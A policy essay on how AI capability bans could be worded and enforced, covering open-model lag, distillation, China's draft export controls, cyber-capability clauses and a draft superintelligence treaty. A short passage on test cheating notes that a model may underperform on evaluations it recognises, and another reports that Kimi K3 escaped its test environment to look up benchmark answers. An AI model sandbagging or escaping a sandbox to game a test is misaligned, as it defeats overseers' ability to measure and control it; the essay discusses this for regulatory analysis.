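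These figures allow a rough check on the June order. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score when it was released. But less than five months after the government pulled Fable 5 from the market, anyone could download Kimi, which has a higher general score than Fable 5. That does not mean Kimi is as good at hacking, particularly since Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models are longer for cybersecurity alone. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models directly on hacking tasks and found that two Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months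 through most of 2025.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, measured by the time the tasks take people. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla also finds that the open models' task length is doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

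| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimated lag depends on the choice of test as well as the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so their scores may make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. All the estimates also compare released models, and a laboratory may have had a stronger system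 for months before selling it.

### What the lag means for a national ban

Suppose a law stops the leading American developers from supplying a dangerous capability as soon as they reach it. If foreign developers are 6.5 months behind and keep their pace, the ban delays the capability by 6.5 months, after which it becomes available from abroad.

Legislatures seldom act immediately. The EU's ban on nudification took effect about eleven months after the Grok scandal, which is quick for a law. A ban on that timetable would take effect more than four months after the foreign version appeared. The Commerce Department acted against Fable in only three days, but the instrument it used named one company and defined no capability. A country that wants both speed and a precise, uniform rule would have to write the rule before any developer reaches the capability.

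The other assumption, that foreign developers keep their pace once the leaders stop, is even less certain. A gap of 6.5 months would take 13 months to close if they slowed to half that pace, and a little over four months if they sped up by half. They might slow down because they could no longer learn from the leaders' products, or speed up because they gained the leaders' customers and revenue. The historical lag doesn't show which effect would be larger, because the leaders never stopped during the period it covers.

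Much depends on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities in this way. Three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in September 2026.

Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one cause among several. Chinese officials defend distillation as a normal technique, and American developers' terms of service restrict it only when the aim is to build a competing product. A ban in the United States would also slow foreign developers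 if the American official is right, because they could not copy answers that no American model gives, but they could continue largely on their own if distillation is only one of several causes.

Distillation could also help the Commerce Department defend its order. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department will argue that giving someone access to a model is equivalent to releasing its technology, because a determined user can extract the model's abilities. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner compiled software as this kind of export, even though a programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat AI models differently.

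### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one of the aims, and that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain free to export.

The draft would do little to stop leakage from an American ban, because it doesn't cover the two easiest ways to use a Chinese model from abroad. It would require permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, so existing copies of Kimi or Qwen would stay legal. The Commerce Department took almost the opposite approach to remote access,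 counting a foreigner's use of Fable as an export.

Under the draft, exporting future open-weight models would still require a licence, though a simplified one. China could use this requirement to hold back a model it considered dangerous or too valuable to share. Exporters of the listed technologies must also register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If China did withhold its best models, the lag would grow for reasons unrelated to American law.

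### Are national bans self-defeating?

Many critics of the June measures argued that the restrictions would help China. Stratfor warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) considers restrictions on one laboratory's model largely pointless now that freely available models are nearly as capable.

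The argument is that when a ban removes a capability from domestic developers, foreign developers offer it within months and customers who want it move to them. The revenue then pays for the foreign developers' next models, while domestic security teams lose tools that attackers can still get. The customers may also end up with a less careful supplier. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

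Delay can still be valuable, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders who get a tool six months early can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable one. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos relied on this. But a repair doesn't protect users until they receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, had turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Delay is also less useful against harms that defenders can't prevent with repairs, such as the fake nudes covered by the EU ban.

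A second reply is based on the size of the home market. In the first section's example, both developers prefer a ban as long as a foreign provider takes less than 4 from each of them. Suppose each earns 30 of its 50 at home and 20 abroad, and a foreign provider of the banned capability wins 15 percent of customers wherever it can sell. If it can sell everywhere, it takes 7.5 from each, and both would be better off without a ban. If the ban also keeps it out of the home market, it takes only 3 from each, and both still gain from the ban.

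A ban on supply therefore protects domestic developers better if it covers everyone who sells in the country, as the EU's does. The June order instead restricted what one American company could provide to foreigners and left foreign companies free to sell to Americans.

Open weights weaken this reply, because a downloaded model has no seller for the law to exclude. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. American law may limit the options further: *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate such models. Mozilla, which supports open models, reports that Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. A government could still forbid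 companies to host a model or build products on it. A bank or hospital would probably obey, but a criminal with a copy on a private computer would not. Such a ban is therefore more likely to protect domestic developers' sales than to keep the capability from the people it is meant to stop.

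## How a ban on offensive cyber capability could be worded

A uniform ban, unlike the Commerce Department's order against Fable, would have to define publicly what a model must not be able to do. Offensive cyber capability, the ability to break into computer systems or damage them, is often proposed for such a ban. Schwab and colleagues note that it is one of the subjects of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 to seek an international agreement on what AI must never do. Participants at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance, also listed it.

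### Why hacking ability is hard to isolate

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make the software do something its author did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Finding a vulnerability requires much the same skills as finding any other bug, because both involve reading code closely and working out how it handles unexpected input. Defenders write exploits too. A working exploit proves that a flaw is serious, which helps a company decide what to repair first, and the company can later use it to test the repair. Many companies also pay specialists to break into their networks. Unlike criminals, these specialists have the owner's permission, but nobody can tell that from the code.

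Hacking ability can grow during training in ways developers did not plan. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a close reading of Moonshot's launch announcement, Maier reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company expanded the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to build a hacking model. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said the hacking ability of its GLM-5.3 model had grown faster than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Unlike a chemical company buying a banned ingredient, an AI developer may therefore acquire a banned capability without noticing.

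### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Legislators have little experience writing capability bans. Schwab and colleagues searched the AI rules of 19 national jurisdictions and the EU and found 127 prohibitions that apply to general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a specified harm however it comes about. About half of the use bans are binding law, compared with only about a fifth of the capability bans. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India wrote 19 of the 24 capability bans, and these countries rely largely on "should" language that creates no real duty.

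None of the 127 prohibitions covers offensive cyber capability, and only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None states a level of capability at which it takes effect.

The strictest bans are the least likely to specify how violations would be detected. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no method. Many of these are in criminal statutes or ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to a regulatory system that already has a supervisor. More than half of all 127 bans do not specify who would detect a breach, and only about eight name a monitor other than the regulated party.

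The researchers chose jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. They also wanted a spread of regions and languages they could read, so the sample does not represent the world. They worked from official texts published by 30 July 2026, used AI to help extract many of the provisions, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. Each section of a law or guideline normally counts as one record, so a long statute can produce more prohibitions than a short one of equal force, and the totals are a poor measure of strictness.

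The study also leaves out defence and national security rules, where governments might well address hacking tools. It generally excludes laws that never mention AI, such as ordinary computer-crime laws, which punish a break-in whether or not the intruder used AI. The study found no civilian AI rule against the capability in these jurisdictions, but they may still prohibit AI-assisted hacking under other laws.

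### Three possible clauses

A legislature could define the forbidden system by its purpose, its measured ability or the material its developer trained it on. These invented clauses show the difference:

| Basis | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Nobody may supply an AI system intended for entering computers without their owners' permission. |
| Measured ability | Nobody may supply an AI system that solves more than half of the tasks in the official hacking test. |
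| Training content | Nobody may supply an AI model trained on material that teaches people to exploit software flaws. |

### Purpose, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons posed a similar problem, because many poisons are also industrial raw materials. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines for AI partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage.

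The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now binding 193 states, defines a weapon mainly by purpose. Under its "general-purpose criterion", any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Chlorine that a waterworks may legally hold would therefore become a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb.

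The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and where inspectors go.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Some peaceful uses, in modest quantities | Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks | Declaration above a yearly amount that ranges from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne |
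| 3 | Large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, a raw material for plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, possible inspection above 200 |

A chemical that appears on none of the treaty's schedules can still be an illegal weapon. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents from the Soviet weapons programme. Novichoks were not on the schedules, but using one as a weapon already violated the treaty. In November 2019 the member states added them to Schedule 1, which made them subject to the rules on declaration and inspection. It was the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect. If the treaty had relied on its lists alone, a new nerve agent would have been legal until the members listed it, which is the same weakness that the EU's molecule-by-molecule bans had.

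Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons compare a plant's equipment, stocks and records with what its government has declared, and they may take samples. Quantity helps them judge purpose, since a laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly hold a few grams of nerve agent but not ten tonnes. A member state may also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

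The quantity of software someone holds doesn't show its purpose, because a defender and a criminal can use the same model and each needs only one copy. An inspector enforcing the purpose clause would have to rely on advertisements, design documents, customer contracts and records of whose networks the customers had permission to enter. That evidence might be enough against a company that sells a break-in tool on a criminal forum. The clause would wrongly catch few people, mainly vendors whose customers probe public websites without permission to warn the owners about weaknesses.

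A ban on models built for offensive hacking would exempt almost every general-purpose developer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards stopped neither exploit development nor offensive operations. Moonshot could still truthfully say that it built Kimi for programming and other general work. A developer that refuses hacking requests would therefore keep losing customers to one that doesn't, and both would be within the law.

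Legislators could add the foreseeable-outcome test from the EU's nudification ban, so that developers of general-purpose AI would also need adequate safeguards. A filter can recognise a nude in a finished image, but it may be unable to tell an attack from an authorised test because the code can be identical. An adequate safeguard would therefore have to check who the customer is and whose network is the target. A company can make these checks for a service it hosts, but not for a model that people download.

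China's draft export controls show how difficult such a ban is to word. According to EconoTimes, they would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's reason, reported in Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), is that attackers could use such code against information infrastructure and to bypass national security defences. The draft appears to separate finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it. But "malicious" describes the writer's aim, and a bank's own testers may write the same exploit as a thief. Final rules that treated all exploit code as malicious would stop a Chinese security company from exporting its testing tools, but if the rules made an exception for testing,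 any exporter could claim it.

### Measured ability

A test score avoids arguments about intention and measures the dangerous ability more directly than a limit on training compute, the proxy in the draft treaty against superintelligence. But a score depends heavily on the test and on how the testers count.

The two government institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The test measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit, and The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Anthropic used the same benchmark but counted only complete exploits. EconoTimes reports that, by this count, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). A legal limit of "50 percent on ExploitBench" would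 be unclear unless the law specified how to count.

Chance could also determine which models a ban covers. A limit of 13 percent on complete exploits would permit GLM-5.3 and ban Mythos Preview, which had six more successes in 410 attempts. The margin of error on each score is at least three percentage points, so a repeat of the test could easily reverse the result.

The law would also have to specify how many attempts a model gets at each task. Moonshot's hacking test allows three, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 81 percent of the tasks. If every task were equally hard and each try independent, the model would succeed about 42.5 percent of the time on a single try, because the chance of three failures would be 0.575³, or 19 percent. With ten tries it would solve more than 99 percent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual differences would be smaller, but the same model could pass or fail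 depending on how many tries the tester allowed.

Any fixed limit would soon be out of date. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, another hacking test, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A legislator could not have used those scores to tell which level was dangerous. Closed models have since begun to succeed on the test, and Irregular found Kimi K3 much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models.

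Moonshot avoids a fixed number by comparing its models with those of its rivals. The Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot adds that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A law could copy this rule by allowing an open release only after closed models had been at the same level for a set period. Such a law would never go out of date, but it would eventually permit any level of ability that the leading developers reached, so it would delay the capability's spread without banning it.

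Even a reliable score does not measure how much harm a model would enable. Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on the best methods for modelling AI risk, although the EU's code of practice calls for developers to use the "state of the art". The most useful test would compare what people can do with and without the model. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two provisions in their sample.

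#### Cheating and later changes

If a model would be banned for scoring too high on an official test, its developer has a reason to make it score low. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI developer could similarly train a model to fail tasks that look like the official test, and a model that recognises a test might also underperform without being told to. Inspectors could make underperformance harder to hide by keeping the tasks secret and by checking for models that program very well but fail simple security problems. They could also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples, since an ability that appears after very little training was probably already there.

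Scores can also be too high. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A regulator who relied on such a score might ban a model for an ability it lacked, though the escape itself would be some evidence of hacking skill.

A model's capabilities may also change after it passes the test if the developer updates it, customers connect it to new tools, or someone with the weights trains it further. Jackson and colleagues assess whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, because the risk depends on more than the model. A law could require developers to repeat the test after each major update and to include the tools they supply. It could do little about someone who retrains a downloaded copy, so inspectors would need to test open-weight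 models more rigorously before release by trying to restore any skill the developer had removed.

The score clause would wrongly cover many products sold to defenders, and probably the best programming assistants. Since programming is a large part of what customers pay for, the absolute loss could be large. The clause would also miss systems that score just below the limit and systems with dangerous skills the test doesn't measure, such as tricking employees into revealing their passwords.

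An inspector would need the final weights, enough computing power to run the tests and the authority to stop a release. Few inspectors have that authority. Britain's institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Time is also short. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left the testers eleven days at most before anyone could download the weights.

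Scores could have a more modest role, modeled on the chemical treaty. A high score could trigger a declaration and an inspection, as a chemical's listing on a schedule does, while the ban itself would depend on purpose and safeguards. A testing error would then lead to an inspection instead of a banned product. The drawback is that the law would no longer forbid the capability itself.

### Training content

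Moonshot has tried something close to what the training clause would require. It traced its model's hacking ability to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives rewards for success. It removed both before the open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested how well versions trained with and without this material could write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Constantin also reports scores for Moonshot's previous model and a rival.

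| Open-weight model or version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material, never released | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points. But with the material, K3.1 Pro had scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so about five sixths of the improvement remained.

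One explanation is that most hacking ability comes from general programming ability. In that case, a ban on training material could make a large difference only if it also made models worse at programming. Another explanation is that Moonshot's filter missed much of the relevant text. According to Maier, the new model also has the same base as K3, so it may have kept what K3 had learned from security material in earlier training. A model that had never been trained on such material might do far worse. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because the test is internal and Moonshot has not released the version that scored 90.5 percent.

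The removal seems to have done little harm to the model's ordinary programming ability. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro solved 65.7 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of the 58.2 percent of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A common rule that required only this removal might therefore meet little resistance.

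A uniform rule would also achieve little. Moonshot's restraint lowered the best open score by only 4.8 points, because DeepSeek's open model already scored 85.7 percent. If the rule had reduced DeepSeek's score by the same 9.5 points as Kimi's, the best of these open models would have been Kimi at 81 percent. That would have roughly doubled the effect of Moonshot acting alone, but still left a very capable hacking model free to download.

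A stricter version of the clause would also cover material that serves defensive purposes. Security textbooks and university courses explain how attacks work so that programmers can prevent them, and the notes released with a software fix often describe the flaw. A coding assistant trained without any of this material might write less secure programs. A developer could also break a strict clause by overlooking a few pages among trillions of words of training data.

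Someone who wanted the capability could get around the clause in several ways. A developer could train on general code, which evidently teaches much of the skill. It could also use distillation, which means training on another model's answers, because those answers might contain security knowledge without looking like security material. Distillation may pass the skill on imperfectly, since The Decoder suggests it may explain why Kimi K3 lagged so far behind American models on exploits. And a user can download a compliant model and train it on the missing material.

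An inspector would examine the training text, the practice tasks and the records of each training run. Software could search the text for security material, though, as with Moonshot's filter, it would be hard to decide what counts. The inspector would also have to confirm that these were the files the developer had used. Inspecting the finished weights instead would not be enough, because a model that can write exploits may have learned to do so from permitted code.

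### Would a ban disarm defenders?

The main objection to all three clauses is that criminals would ignore them while defenders obeyed. Moonshot justifies releasing its weights with a related argument, that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

The objection is stronger now than it would have been a year ago. Raschka reports that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, and no law can recall downloaded copies. Under a complete ban, attackers would keep tools at that level and law-abiding companies could buy nothing better. The ban would still deny attackers future improvements, provided developers everywhere obeyed it, but defenders would have to repair today's flaws without AI help of the same quality.

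Supporters of a ban can reply that it needn't treat everyone alike. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep small amounts of nerve agent to develop protective equipment and antidotes, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos followed a similar principle. A law could forbid general supply but license supply to defenders vetted by a regulator. It could also regulate separate tasks differently, as China's draft does, so that more people could use a model that finds flaws and proposes repairs than one that writes exploits. This would help attackers less, though a skilled attacker can already learn where to look from a description of a flaw.

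Licences would suit large security companies better than the hospitals, small firms and volunteer programmers who maintain much of the world's older software. These groups have the fewest staff to apply for one and perhaps the most to gain from automated help. Licensed companies could inspect software on their behalf, but someone would have to pay. Theft is also a greater danger with models than with chemicals, because a thief can copy one stolen model for any number of people.

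A licensing system would reduce the absolute loss, since developers could still sell to defenders. But a developer that accepted any customer who claimed to test security would win business from one that asked for proof, so every developer would have to vet customers to the same standard.

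## The draft treaty against superintelligence

Even a strict national rule leaves a country's developers competing with foreign ones that don't have to follow it, whereas a treaty could bind them all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, with fifteen articles and the reasons for each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

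The drafters don't ask governments to accept that conclusion. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction reason enough to stop. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

They want a global halt because they expect a partial one to fail quickly. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without wider enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

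### The limit on training

Under Article I, each member promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council where each has a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work.

Nobody knows at what point training becomes dangerous, so the detailed rules limit the size of training runs. They measure size in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

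| Training run | Rule | Drafters' reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | Below the level they expect to be dangerous with 2025 methods |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned | Governments can't recall models already released, but can stop large changes to them |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Shows the technical body how fast AI is improving |
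| Less than 10²² operations | Free | Models of this size have appeared harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident |

The ceiling is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the limit by then. The drafters set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms, though they describe all their numbers as guesses. They would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

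A developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The technical body could exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the ceiling. People could keep using existing models.

### Registering the chips

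The treaty also controls hardware, to stop developers from evading the limit on training by working in secret. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would update their registers every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because a few companies dominate production. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

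The figure of 16 H100s fits the training limits. According to Scher and colleagues, an undeclared cluster of that size, running efficiently, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

Larger hidden clusters are a greater danger. The drafters think intelligence services could find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1 percent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, stayed hidden in one place, they could reach the banned level in 12 days.

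### Limits on research

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the number of operations needed about sevenfold. Article VIII therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modelling. The drafters call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no way to hold AI at a fixed level without them.

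To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced models. A ban on new ideas is much harder to verify than a register of chips. The drafters concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

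### Inspectors and outsiders

Inspectors at declared facilities would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could also prevent training.

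Members could ask to inspect a suspected secret site, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. But the Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft compensates by protecting whistleblowers, offering them asylum, and forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance.

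States that refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, much as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol cut non-parties off from trade in CFCs. States outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips inside member states.

The draft's enforcement provisions go much further than the Montreal Protocol's. If a state pursues superintelligence anyway, Article XII allows members to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Members agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a state outside the treaty would not have agreed to this. The drafters defend the threat by arguing that a single success anywhere could be fatal. A member that wants to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

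### A ban defined by its outcome

Many campaigners ask for something simpler, a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that could cause human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a corporate lawyer called Katalina objected that authorities could not prove a violation under this definition until extinction had happened and nobody was left to enforce the law.

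This slightly overstates the problem, since a law could forbid systems that *might* cause extinction. But a prosecutor would then have to prove a possibility that nobody can safely test, and the company's experts would deny it.

The lawyer accepts that ordinary law is full of vague terms. Courts can draw an imperfect line between murder and manslaughter because society survives their mistakes and the threat of prison discourages people from testing the boundary. An AI ban would more likely carry fines, as the EU's does, and companies would operate close to the line, as they do when avoiding tax. The post recommends copying nuclear agreements, which set measurable limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and making developers liable for crossing a limit regardless of intent. For AI, it suggests limits on abilities such as a system's capacity to copy itself without help or systematically deceive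 people.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that most serious proposals already limit computing power, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad. Another argued that a campaign slogan doesn't need the precision of a statute, since the American ban on "assault weapons" had a vague name but its text listed specific models and magazine sizes. A third said the same law showed the danger of precision, because it banned rifles partly for looking military and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. This reader wanted American and Chinese leaders to publish a list of forbidden activities and threaten force against anyone who found a route to superintelligence that the list had missed. The lawyer replied that companies' lawyers would still look for loopholes in whatever text governments signed.

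The draft treaty uses both kinds of definition. Article II defines superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is the kind of wording the lawyer rejects. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove only the size of the training run. The lawyer thinks limits on computing power are a blunt proxy that companies will learn to satisfy on paper, though they are easier to apply than a ban on "extinction-risk AI".

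### How quickly a compute limit wears out

The proxy's main weakness is that a fixed number of operations produces more capability every year. The drafters assumed that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the factor at about six. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model as capable as one that needed 36 times as many operations at the start.

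The monitoring threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. It is a hundredth of the banned level, so once algorithms are 100 times more efficient, a developer could match an originally banned run without telling anyone.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed limit permits after two years | Time until an unmonitored run matches one originally banned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times, if the research ban mostly works | 2.25 times the original | 11 years |
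| 3 times, the drafters' assumption | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times, the later estimate | 36 times | 2.6 years |

The faster rates assume that thousands of people are working on better algorithms with plenty of chips. The treaty would stop most of that work, so those rates are a worst case. But the drafters expect that the halt could last for decades, and even at the slowest rate in the table, training would become more than 3,000 times as efficient in 20 years.

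The technical body's director could lower the limits at once in an emergency, and the Council would have 30 days to confirm the change. A lower limit on operations is easy to write down, but the chip limit would have to fall with it. After a 36-fold gain, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could do in 20 days what had taken two years. To make the same work take two years again, governments would have to monitor anything more powerful than about half an H100, which is close to the power of home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

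Training size is a poor guide to a model's ability. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than additional computing power. A law that covered only models above 10²⁶ would have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year.

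The treaty's ceiling is a hundred times lower, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show that the treaty would have missed those models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have exceeded the ceiling fiftyfold. Kaplan also noted that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Claude models needed, which is a good reason to inspect training runs instead of guessing their size from the results. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If that is right, controlling chips slows both training and the search for better algorithms.

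A limit on training also does not cover the computing power a model uses while it answers. Models that reason at length before replying can solve harder problems without further training. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a treaty signed today would probably have to restrict what people do with existing models as well. The drafters warned that waiting would make such controls necessary and that the controls would be more intrusive.

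### What a halt would need

Some of the necessary tools don't exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) listed 35 measures that could help stop dangerous AI work and rated how ready each one was. Fifteen of them, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers, faced no technical obstacle. Twelve needed significant work, and the other eight had no working prototype. Those eight included chips that report their own location and models that nobody can retrain for a dangerous purpose.

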